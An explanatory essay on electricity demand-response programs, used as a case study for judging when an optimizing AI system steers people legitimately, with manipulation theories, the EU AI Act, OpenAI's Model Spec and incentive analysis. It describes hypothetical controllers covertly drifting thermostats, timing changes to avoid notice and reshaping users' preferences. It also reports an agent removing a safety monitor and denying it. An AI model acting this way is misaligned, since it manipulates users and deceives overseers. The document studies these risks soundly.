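# Judging when an optimizing system steers people legitimately: evidence from electricity demand programs

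## How electricity programs steer households

Demand response means getting electricity users to cut or shift their use at particular times through prices, payments, requests or remote control. Utilities have run such programs for decades, and millions of households now take part. Some pay more for power in the early evening, and some have a thermostat that a company can adjust remotely. Utilities and their regulators tested many of the programs in randomized trials, which provide unusually detailed evidence of what happens when an organization keeps trying to change people's behavior.

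Electricity demand programs are useful to anyone who has to judge an optimizer, meaning a system that chooses its actions to raise a score, when those actions affect what people do. A recommendation feed is one example of an optimizer, and an AI assistant can be another. Utilities and optimizers both steer people, which here means changing what people do by any means, whether or not the change is legitimate.

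### Why a grid operator wants demand to move

Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment people use it, because grids store only a little of what they carry. If supply falls short of use for long, the operator has to cut off some neighborhoods to keep the rest running. Traditionally, operators let customers use as much as they liked and adjusted the plants' output to match.

Adjusting supply to follow demand gets expensive at the peak, because the system needs enough plants and wires for its busiest hour, often on a hot late afternoon, and part of that equipment stands idle for most of the year. Suppose keeping a plant available costs $100 a year per kilowatt of capacity. That adds 2 cents to each kilowatt-hour if the plant runs 5,000 hours a year, but $2 if it runs only in the 50 busiest hours, which is around ten times what an American household usually pays. Persuading people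 to use one kilowatt less in those 50 hours replaces a kilowatt of the plant's capacity. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, lists avoiding the cost of generators and transmission lines among the aims of these programs, and adds that utilities often run them to comply with state policy.

Demand response is also used in emergencies. In August 2025 a substation failed in the Baltimore area, on the grid that PJM operates across parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's yearly staff report, *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), PJM and the local utility used their programs to cut electricity use by 230 megawatts (MW). By PJM's account, this and a reduction in voltage shrank the blackout from a potential 1,200 MW to 20 MW, for 28 minutes. The 1,200 MW figure is PJM's own estimate of what would have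 happened otherwise, and estimates of this kind are the main weakness of demand response programs.

### The four levers

Some programs steer households through the price of electricity. Time-of-use pricing publishes a higher price for set hours, such as 4 to 9 p.m., so people get into the habit of starting the dishwasher after nine. Critical-peak pricing raises the price steeply on a few days that the utility announces shortly beforehand. Real-time pricing follows the wholesale market hour by hour. Hardly anyone wants to watch hourly prices, so in practice the household needs a device that responds to them automatically. All of these require a meter that records use by the hour. FERC puts the number of such meters at 128.4 million at the end of 2023, about 77% of all US meters.

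Payments for reductions turn the price around. The program announces an event, a period of a few hours in which it asks for, pays for or carries out a reduction. It then pays each household for using less than its baseline, an estimate of what the household would have used without the event:

payment = rate × (baseline − metered use)

At $1 per kilowatt-hour, a household with a baseline of 6 kilowatt-hours that uses 4 earns $2. The meter measures the 4, but no instrument can measure the baseline, so the program calculates it, typically from the household's use on earlier days. A customer who runs every appliance on those earlier days raises the baseline and earns more for the same behavior during the event.

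With remote control, a household agrees once, and a company then adjusts its appliances by sending them signals. The company can let the house warm up by a few degrees, stop the water heater for some hours while the tank still holds hot water, or delay charging a car plugged in at six until after midnight, so that it is still full by morning. Remote control is attractive because people may notice very little. For the same reason, it raises the hardest questions about consent, since nobody in the home has to choose anything on the day.

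Some programs steer households with messages alone, without using money or control. The best-known example is the home energy report, a regular letter or email that compares a household's energy use with that of similar neighbors. These reports save a small amount of energy on average. Grid operators also make public appeals. New England's operator, for example, can ask people to use less electricity when its reserves run short.

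FERC classifies these programs differently in its official statistics. Its definition of demand response covers reactions to prices and incentive payments, so it excludes letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbors'. It counts remote control as an incentive program and some rebates as pricing programs.

### One thermostat event, from signal to payment

Peak Perks is a program in the Canadian province of Ontario for households with central air conditioning and an internet-connected thermostat. A household receives $75 for signing up, then $20 for staying enrolled. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the province's grid operator, covers the program's first two summers in enough detail to follow it through a single afternoon.

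On days when the program expects high electricity use, it schedules an event, most often from 4 to 7 p.m. The program's contractor works with several makes of thermostat, and the household may get a notice on the thermostat's display, in its app, or by text or email. Before the event, the air conditioner runs harder than usual to cool the house. In 2024, this precooling raised use by 0.546 kilowatts (kW) per thermostat over the hour before each event.

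In a home normally kept at 23°C, for example, the thermostat's target might rise to 25°C at four o'clock. The precooled room is well below the new target, so the air conditioner stops. The air warms slowly because the walls and furniture are still cool, and the air conditioner starts again only if the room reaches 25°C, to hold it there. Anyone who finds this too warm can override the adjustment by turning the thermostat back down, which ends the adjustment for this event but leaves the household in the program. At seven the old target returns, and the air conditioner has to remove the heat that built up. The resulting rise in electricity use, called snapback, was 0.173 kW per participant in the first hour afterwards.

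During the nine events of 2024, the average home in the study drew 1.25 kW instead of 1.84 kW, a cut of 0.59 kW, or about a third. Together, about 139,000 participants reduced demand by 82 MW on average and by 101 MW on the best day. Huston and colleagues also found that some participants did not know when events had taken place.

Payment comes last. Ontario pays by prepaid card, and a household gets the same $20 whether it cut its electricity use a lot or a little that afternoon. Programs elsewhere usually pay through a credit on the electricity bill, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025). Some programs pay for performance. Under a home-battery pilot that Arizona's regulator approved in March 2025, customers accept up to 60 events a year, and their utility pays them $110 a year for each kilowatt their battery delivers on average.

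### Who runs the programs, who profits and who checks

Most households encounter demand response through their utility. A grid operator and an aggregator may also be involved. The grid operator buys reductions in electricity use in a wholesale market, much as it buys power, and the aggregator is a company that enrolls many customers and sells their combined reduction. State commissions approve the programs that utilities offer. Martucci (2026) reported in *Illinois regulators approve ComEd VPP under new clean energy law* that Illinois regulators approved one for ComEd, a Chicago-area utility, in July 2026. FERC approves the rules of most US wholesale markets.

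Demand response revenue in PJM's market more than tripled in a year to $523.6 million in 2025, and 88% of it was for emergency response (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). An aggregator earns the difference between what the market pays it and what it passes on to customers, less its costs. The utility gains by buying less power at peak hours. Other customers may also gain if the program costs less than the plants it replaces, which is not guaranteed. In 2024 the benefits of Peak Perks covered less than half of its running costs, though Ontario's grid operator expects that to improve as start-up costs fall.

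Regulators want independent, published evaluations because the public pays for savings that no meter can record, and the company selling them often estimates the amount. In Ontario, the contractor estimated savings from how long air conditioners ran, assuming that each one drew 3.5 kW. Huston and colleagues used whole-home meter readings and found, on average, 60% of the savings that the contractor had reported. Unlike the contractor's data, these readings included the fans that 30 to 44% of surveyed participants switched on to stay cool, and they covered homes whose thermostats were off or had lost their internet connection. A convenient assumption is enough to produce such a gap, and nothing here suggests bad faith.

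Some companies in these programs act in bad faith. FERC found that Ketchup Caddy had offered customers' reductions into the market of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, without those customers' knowledge or consent. It set a $25 million penalty. In January 2025 Voltus, a large aggregator, settled an investigation into its conduct in the same market by giving up $7.1 million of revenue and paying a $10.9 million penalty. MISO has since tightened its rules. Sellers must now attest in writing that they cut their use, and must provide meter data to prove it. When a customer has too few ordinary days on record, MISO now sets the baseline from the five days of lowest use in the preceding 45, instead of the five highest. In October 2026 FERC also approved tougher penalties for resources in MISO that fail to perform (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties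 for nonperforming demand-side resources*). Two commissioners urged the parties to watch whether the rules drive out resources that perform well.

The best remedy for a doubtful baseline is a randomized trial, in which people are assigned by chance to get the program or not. With enough people in each group, the groups differ at the start only by luck, and researchers can calculate limits on how much of a later difference luck could explain. Any larger difference in what the groups do afterwards is the effect of the program.

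In Ontario, the evaluators randomly split the study's participants into two halves. One half had its thermostats adjusted during events in June and August 2024, and the other half during events in July and September. On each event day, the half without adjustments showed how much electricity the other half would have used without them.

Because the trial was randomized, its result is sound for the people in it, but they were only the small fraction of the program's participants who had agreed to share their meter data. Their air conditioners ran less than other participants' did, so Huston and colleagues infer that savings outside the study may have been about 16% larger. If so, true savings were around 70% of what the contractor claimed, which is somewhat closer to the claim than the trial's result alone.

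### How many people, and what a virtual power plant is

The most recent federal count, which FERC published in December 2025, shows that 10.6 million customers were in incentive programs in 2023, including programs with remote control, and 18.2 million were on prices that vary with time. Adding the two figures would double-count any household that appears in both. Both figures include businesses, but homes make up most of the first group. In 2015, they accounted for 8.1 million of 9.1 million customers, according to EIA's *Table 10.8. Demand Response*.

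Enrollment can change sharply at a single utility. One Michigan utility accounted for 1.5 million additional customers on time-varying prices in 2023, while one in the Mountain states reported about 720,000 fewer customers in incentive programs. Changes this large look like decisions by companies rather than by individual households.

Households provide a small share of demand reduction relative to their number. Calling on every utility's retail programs at once in 2023 would have cut demand by about 30,500 MW, with under a third of that from homes and 45% from industry. These figures are potential savings, which can differ from actual savings. In 2015, utilities put the potential of their residential programs at 8,703 MW but obtained 3,430 MW. The wholesale markets, which FERC counts separately, had 33,272 MW of demand response in 2024, enough to meet 6.5% of their peak demand. In 2025,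 the City of Austin's utility cut its peaks by an estimated 57 MW on average, and it aims for 270 MW by 2035.

Much of the recent growth is in what are called virtual power plants. In a virtual power plant, one controller runs a large set of batteries, thermostats, heat pumps and similar devices in many buildings, so that grid operators can use them together like a power station. The term overlaps heavily with demand response, since it also covers thermostat programs like Ontario's. The main addition is batteries, which can send power out as well as reduce what a home takes in.

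The totals for virtual power plants come from industry researchers, not regulators. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that North America has about 37.5 gigawatts (GW) across roughly 2,000 of them, according to Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026). In *Virtual Power Plant Flipbook*, Brehm, Komos and colleagues (2026) tracked growth from 28.9 GW in 2023 to 38.6 GW in 2025. Homes are again the smaller part. They supplied 10.2% of the capacity that virtual power plants sold in wholesale markets in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024*.

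The buyers are also changing. In October 2026 Google agreed to fund a further gigawatt in PJM's region to help supply its data centers. Voltus, the aggregator from the settlement above, will enroll the homes and businesses and pay them. Bonner (2026) reported in *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM* that Tesla, the solar company Sunrun and the thermostat aggregator Renew Home had announced a plan to deliver more than 16 GW to utilities and data center companies. In deals like these, the company funding a household's reduction may have no other dealings with that household.

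### The operator's position

The operator of such a program has a measurable target, such as a number of megawatts to cut at five o'clock. It knows only part of what happens to the people involved. It has meter readings, the hours that an air conditioner ran and a record of overrides, but it cannot tell whether a household that did not object was comfortable, away from home or unaware that anything had happened. It also has ways to change what those people do, and its revenue depends on the target and only loosely on how the afternoon felt to them.

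An AI system that recommends, advises or schedules can be in much the same position as an electricity program. Its score might be clicks, completed tasks or kilowatt-hours shifted. Its data on users comes from logs, and it influences them through what it shows them, offers them or does for them. In both cases the score can rise while the person is no better off, and the operator will see the score first. But the AI system has much greater reach. Ontario's program made one kind of adjustment on nine afternoons in a summer, while an AI optimizer can try a different approach on each person many times a day and keep whichever one works.

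## Choosing a standard for manipulation

A utility can save the same kilowatt-hour at five o'clock by publishing a higher price or by turning up a customer's thermostat without telling anyone. Most people would accept the price but object to the thermostat. Explaining why requires a standard, meaning a stated rule for when influence on people is illegitimate. Manipulation is influence that fails the standard. Philosophers, AI researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed standards that disagree even about everyday cases, so the choice of standard can determine the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence.

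### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Much influence, such as charm, nagging and guilt trips, falls between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the main attempts to explain which influence of this kind is manipulative.

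One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising if they were as effective as people imagine. It leaves out guilt trips, because someone who gives in to one has still thought about what to do. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, which would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for a job interview manipulative. The philosopher Moti Gorin avoids both problems by asking whether the influence deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target goes on reasoning normally. An optimizer comes close to meeting this test because it keeps whatever raises its score, and so gives people good reasons only when they work best.

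Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. Failing to notice an influence is therefore not enough to make it manipulation. Some participants in Ontario's thermostat program did not know when events had taken place, but they had signed up for such events, and anyone who received a notice could have found out at a glance. The usual objection is that nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative even though they happen in full view. Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide that either.

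Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs, desires and other mental states have standards. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make another person's mental states fall short of these standards. This doesn't require a lie, since someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. Philosophers who favor this approach disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The factual version is easier to apply to software, because an optimizer may have no opinion about whether a feeling is appropriate.

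Nagging is again a difficulty, which Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" tries to include. It holds that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. It isn't obvious that all pressure works this way, because a nagged parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged the matter well.

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This test covers more cases than the hidden-influence and trickery accounts because it doesn't require concealment or falsehood. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently", since people don't want to reflect on every small choice, such as whether to switch on a light. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition will capture the ordinary concept,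 but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for the legal right against certain forms of manipulation that he proposed in 2025.

Pressure accounts start from cases that other accounts don't easily explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing is uncomfortable. Pressure becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Most philosophers who hold pressure accounts claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

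Given this record, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no boundary between manipulation and other influence. Anne Barnhill suggests naming the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, then asking whether that feature is a problem. Barnhill's advice is probably the most useful for someone judging an optimizer, who can check for concealment, falsehood and pressure separately without first deciding which of them defines manipulation.

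An act can be manipulative without being wrong on balance. The common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, so other considerations can defeat or outweigh the objection to it. Few philosophers, for example, would condemn an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But a benefit to the person manipulated is not enough to remove the objection. If it were, the long debate over well-meant nudges would have ended as soon as someone showed that a nudge helped.

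Many argue that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss disputes this, arguing that the target still makes a choice and that much manipulation, in courtship for example, is harmless or even valuable. One reply is that false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, even if they make their own choices.

### Four axes for AI systems

Software can influence people in ways that nobody intended. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility and found that existing definitions of manipulation vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

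A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behavior, beliefs or preferences would raise the reward it receives in training. It may still never act on the incentive, for instance because it has too little data to learn how to influence them.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. By their definition, a system intends a behavior if it does something like reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects its objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

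Intent is a hard standard to apply to software. Suppose a controller earns points for every hour a thermostat stays at a high setting and loses points for every override. Through trial and error, it settles on raising the temperature very slowly, because people reverse large jumps and ignore small ones. The controller may have no representation of people, let alone of what they notice. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to do at least as well as any of them. That expectation must be based on the agent's own model of the world and its own goals. Researchers can't readily find either one in language models or in many systems that learn by trial and error.

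Researchers may be able to test whether a system intends to manipulate people by blocking a tactic and watching whether the system finds another with the same effect on them. Suppose a household starts getting a message about every change its controller makes during the day, and the controller then moves its changes to three in the morning. That would look like planning around the household's attention. Carroll and colleagues think this kind of test could help measure intent, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it or how much of it should count as manipulation.

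A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would also count a covert, harmful action that a system took only once, while trying actions at random. Michael Klenk proposes a middle course, defining manipulation as influence exerted without caring whether the method shows people reasons for what they do. A related option is to call a system manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. This seems the most workable choice for a utility or an AI company because, even if the controller has no intentions, an engineer can see the slow rise in its logs and a manager can decide to keep it.

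Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The claim about coercion looks too strong, because a customer who gives in to a tenth reminder could have ignored it. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people misunderstand how systems work, and a survey that asks whether a system influenced them may itself prompt them to answer yes.

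On the harm axis, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it, so the answer depends on what they would have had instead. For a recommendation feed, the alternative could be random posts, posts in order of date, or a competitor's feed, and each gives a different answer. The alternative is clearer for demand programs because a household without one has ordinary electricity service. The control group in a randomized trial shows how much electricity people use in that situation, but not how well off they feel.

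Some researchers would treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids the argument about harm. Carroll and colleagues object that many useful systems exist to influence people. Software that sets the order of math exercises, for example, is useless unless it changes what students believe.

### The legal test in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025). The European Commission issued guidelines two days after the ban took effect. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines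 on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

A case must meet four conditions together, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
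4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

The guidelines largely remove the problem of intent that the word "purposefully" seems to bring back. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which analyzed the draft, says that no human has to have intended to deceive. Another firm, Freshfields, points out that an effect is enough without an objective, and that regulators judge likely effects objectively, from the circumstances and the available information. A controller that came to use a harmful tactic by accident could therefore fall under the ban.

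Under Article 5, distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The harm requirement makes the law much narrower than the philosophical accounts, since few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. An optimizer can therefore comply with Article 5 and still often manipulate people in small ways.

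Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but it can apply even if the system uses no subliminal or deceptive technique. Freshfields gives the example of an AI insurance service that exploits people's economic situation to charge poorer customers more. An optimizer that sets electricity prices household by household could raise the same issue. The guidelines interpret the Act as it stood in February 2025, so anyone relying on them should check Article 5 for amendments.

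### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI companies also write standards for their own products. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, gives the company's reasons for a major revision. OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

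Judgment of this kind gives a model more room to steer people, and one of the revision's five values, facilitating human agency, is directly relevant to that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that applies it to a user who might regret a request. Under that passage, the model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

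This resembles Sunstein's test but limits how the model may use its own forecast. Suppose an energy assistant predicts that a family would happily accept 25°C instead of 23°C if they knew it would save them $40 a month. Under the Spec, the assistant can tell the family about the $40 and ask whether they want the change, but it can't change the setting just because it expects them to agree.

The Spec also gives developers, the businesses that build products on the model, more authority than users. In a utility's app, the utility would be the developer and the household would be the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change within firm limits. The guidance on supporting agency is one of these defaults, so a utility may be able to weaken it.

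The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes a firmer commitment that the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps this commitment. But it doesn't define manipulation, and the accounts above show how much depends on the definition. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

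These documents describe OpenAI's aims, and the company concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI disclosed, a week before the revision, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A written rule about agency is therefore weak evidence of how a deployed system treats people.

### Four cases

The standards are easier to compare on the same examples:

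- **Peak price.** A utility publishes a higher price for 4 to 9 p.m. and tells every customer.
- **Default tariff.** The utility moves all customers to that price unless they ask to stay on a flat rate, and sends each of them one letter about it.
- **Neighbor comparison.** A letter tells a household, truthfully, that it used 20% more electricity than similar homes nearby.
- **Unannounced drift.** An AI controller raises a thermostat's target by a tenth of a degree a day without notice, so that 23°C becomes 25°C in 20 days.

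| Does it count as manipulation? | Peak price | Default tariff | Neighbor comparison | Unannounced drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Partly, through inertia | Partly, through embarrassment | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | No, if the letter is clear | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Only if customers mistake it for advice | Only if the comparison misleads | Yes, if people think it is still 23°C |
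| Too little reflection | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Pressure | For some households | No, if leaving is easy | Mildly | No |
| Article 5 | No | No | Very unlikely | Only with significant harm |

The peak price does well on most tests because it gives people a reason to change their electricity use and lets them decide whether to do so. Some philosophers, such as Claudia Mills, would not call it manipulation, since it changes a person's circumstances and not their mind. The exception is the test for pressure, where the result depends on the household. If the peak adds 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, someone who delays a three-kilowatt-hour dryer load saves 90 cents. But a household that has to run a two-kilowatt air conditioner for a sick relative through all five peak hours pays $3 extra a day, or $90 a month, and has no real way to use less.

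Accounts of manipulation disagree more sharply about default enrollment, which places people in a program unless they ask to leave. The utility's letter discloses everything, but the method works largely because many people never think about the letter. Utilities can fairly reply that every customer has to be on some tariff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with the example of a man on a packed subway train. Everyone there is bound to bump into someone, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The utility still has to justify the default it chose, which is harder if that default mainly benefits the utility than if it suits most customers.

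Whether a neighbor comparison is legitimate depends heavily on whether the "similar" households really are similar. A family of five told that it uses more electricity than the couples next door may feel guilt that doesn't fit its situation, even though the number is true. Noggle's account would count that as trickery if the sender intended it. A fair comparison still applies peer pressure, but the pressure is mild because no neighbor sees the letter.

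The drift is the least objectionable of the four on the pressure account, because nobody pressures the household. This is a good reason not to use that account alone. The drift is objectionable on the other philosophical accounts, but they don't fit it perfectly either. They concern influence on decisions, and the controller changes the room's temperature without waiting for anyone to decide. It influences the people only if they adapt, for example by getting used to the heat and no longer adjusting the thermostat.

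Sophie Gibert's view fits this case better. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some independent right, which here is most obviously the household's right to control its own home. Unless the household agreed to such changes, the drift is wrong whether or not it counts as manipulation. Article 5 would probably permit the drift in most homes, since two degrees rarely cause significant harm, but it might not in an elderly person's home during a heat wave.

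### What evidence can settle

Much of the disagreement over a particular program concerns facts that researchers can check. They can ask people whether they knew about an adjustment and what temperature they thought they had set, and run a trial to find out what people would have done otherwise. They can time how long it takes to leave a tariff and calculate how much a household that can't shift its use loses by staying. Engineers can block a tactic and see whether the system replaces it with another.

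Measurement cannot determine how much reflection is sufficient for a decision worth 90 cents, whether avoiding a blackout justifies relying on inertia, or how many households may lose money so that the rest can save. Whoever judges the system should write down answers to these questions before seeing the results, because a threshold chosen afterwards is easy to adjust until the program passes.

A reasonable starting point is to be strictest about concealment and false beliefs, because people can't object to what they don't know about. Pressure and lack of reflection are more a matter of degree, and how much of either is acceptable should depend on the stakes and how easily people can refuse.

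The hardest value judgment arises when steering changes what people want. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they would like to be influenced and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The answers may conflict, since a family that would have refused a 25°C thermostat setting in June may sincerely prefer it by August, partly because the controller got them used to it. A survey can record both answers, but someone still has to decide which one to use as the standard.

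## Finding what the optimizer gains from changing people

A family that would have refused 25°C in June may prefer it by August, and it is hard to say which preference should count. It is easier to find out whether the controller scored higher by getting the family used to the heat. If it did, further training will tend to reinforce that behavior, even if nobody at the company wants it. A way to score higher by changing people is called an influence incentive, and an engineer can often spot one in the design before the system runs in any home.

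### Reading the score

The analysis should start with the formula that produces the score, because a company's description of its aims may leave out the part that matters. Suppose a thermostat controller earns one point for each kilowatt-hour it saves during events and loses two points for each override. An override then lowers the score by two points and also reduces the savings, because the air conditioner starts again. Dropping the penalty would therefore weaken the controller's incentive to prevent overrides but not remove it.

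The controller has an incentive to change people only if its actions can also change those reactions. Here they probably can, since a family that has spent a month in warm rooms may stop adjusting the thermostat. The controller then benefits from making the family more tolerant of heat, as well as from saving energy.

The baseline needs the same check. If the controller's score depends on a baseline, the controller can inflate that baseline the way a customer can, by running the air conditioner harder on ordinary days. This raises the score even though the household uses more electricity.

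An influence incentive alone doesn't establish manipulation. Incentives are only one of four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ, and a utility that publishes a peak price also has an incentive, since it gains when people run the dishwasher later. The price works by giving people a reason, while the controller would gain from a change in what people can tolerate. It also matters whether the system can act on its incentive. A program that sends every home the same adjustment, whatever happened last time, can't learn to wear anyone down, although its managers might learn to when they redesign it for the next summer.

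### The causal-diagram test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal test. It uses a diagram with one node for the system's decision, one or more for its score, and others for everything relevant in between. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. To check whether the system has an incentive to control something, such as the family's tolerance of heat, one looks for a path along the arrows that passes through it:

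thermostat setting → tolerance of heat → overrides → score

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. It starts with the best policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected score. The policy's settings stay the same, but the family's tolerance is replaced with the tolerance that some other choice of settings would have produced. If this changes the expected score for every policy that ties for best, the system has the incentive. For example, suppose the best policy gets the family used to warm rooms, so that the family overrides two events in ten. A family still used to cool rooms would override six. At two points each, the four extra overrides would lower the score by eight points, so the controller gains eight points through tolerance alone, before counting the energy.

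Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains the path. The absence of a path therefore rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are, but the presence of one shows only that some numbers would create the incentive, and the actual numbers might not. The proof covers a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

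Their main example is a recommender scored on clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the recommender can raise its score by changing opinions. It might learn to show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the score, but showing posts the user would like still does. However, the separate model has to predict what the original user would do. If it is trained on data from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, that influence gets back into the score.

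The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and whoever applies it has to know which arrows to draw. An analyst can check the code to see whether overrides enter the score, but needs evidence about people to tell whether warm rooms make them more tolerant.

The test also doesn't detect side effects. Suppose the company disables the override button and lets nobody leave the program. The controller passes because the family's tolerance no longer affects the score, but the family still sits in a hot house and gets used to it. Passing the test is reassuring only if people can still object in a way that affects the score.

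### Scoring the system on satisfaction

Scoring the system on how satisfied people are doesn't settle whether it steers them legitimately. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a person's preferences can change during the interaction, so someone has to choose which preferences to measure satisfaction against.

They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. Their version has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

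- S is the set of situations the world can be in, such as the temperature of a room.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
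- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in state θ assigns to a step from situation sₜ to situation sₜ₊₁ after action aₜ.

The ordinary version has a single reward function, and the system can't change it. Here the action can change θ, and with it the person's verdict on everything else. If the process runs from step 0 to step H, the three simplest objectives add up the same steps but use different judges:

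- Initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final preferences: Σ R_θH(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If one policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have, it is the natural choice, although a system that maximizes current preferences may still select a different one. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

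### A thermostat agent with one summer to work

In an invented example, a thermostat agent has two possible plans for a twelve-week summer. It can leave the house at 23°C, or it can raise the temperature by half a degree a week for four weeks and then hold it at 25°C. Keeping the house at 25°C saves the family $10 a week, but in June the family would pay $20 a week to avoid that temperature, so the change leaves it $10 a week worse off. Savings and discomfort are both proportional to the rise in temperature. From week five the family is used to the heat and no longer minds it, so it is $10 a week better off.

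Judged by its June preferences, the family loses $2.50, $5, $7.50 and $10 in the first four weeks and $10 in each of the other eight, for a total loss of $105. Judged by its August preferences, it gains those same amounts. If each week is judged by the preferences the family has that week, it loses $25 while it adapts and gains $80 afterwards.

| Whose preferences count | Value of the warm summer | What the agent does |
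|---|---|---|
| June's, all summer (initial) | −$105 | Leaves the house at 23°C |
| Each week's own (current) | +$55 | Warms the house |
| August's, all summer (final) | +$105 | Warms the house |
| Those the family would have had without the agent | −$105 | Leaves the house at 23°C |
| This week's, with no thought for later weeks | −$2.50 in week one | Leaves the house at 23°C |

The family, the house and the prices are the same in every row. The agent is always scored on the family's own satisfaction, so it is neither greedy nor dishonest.

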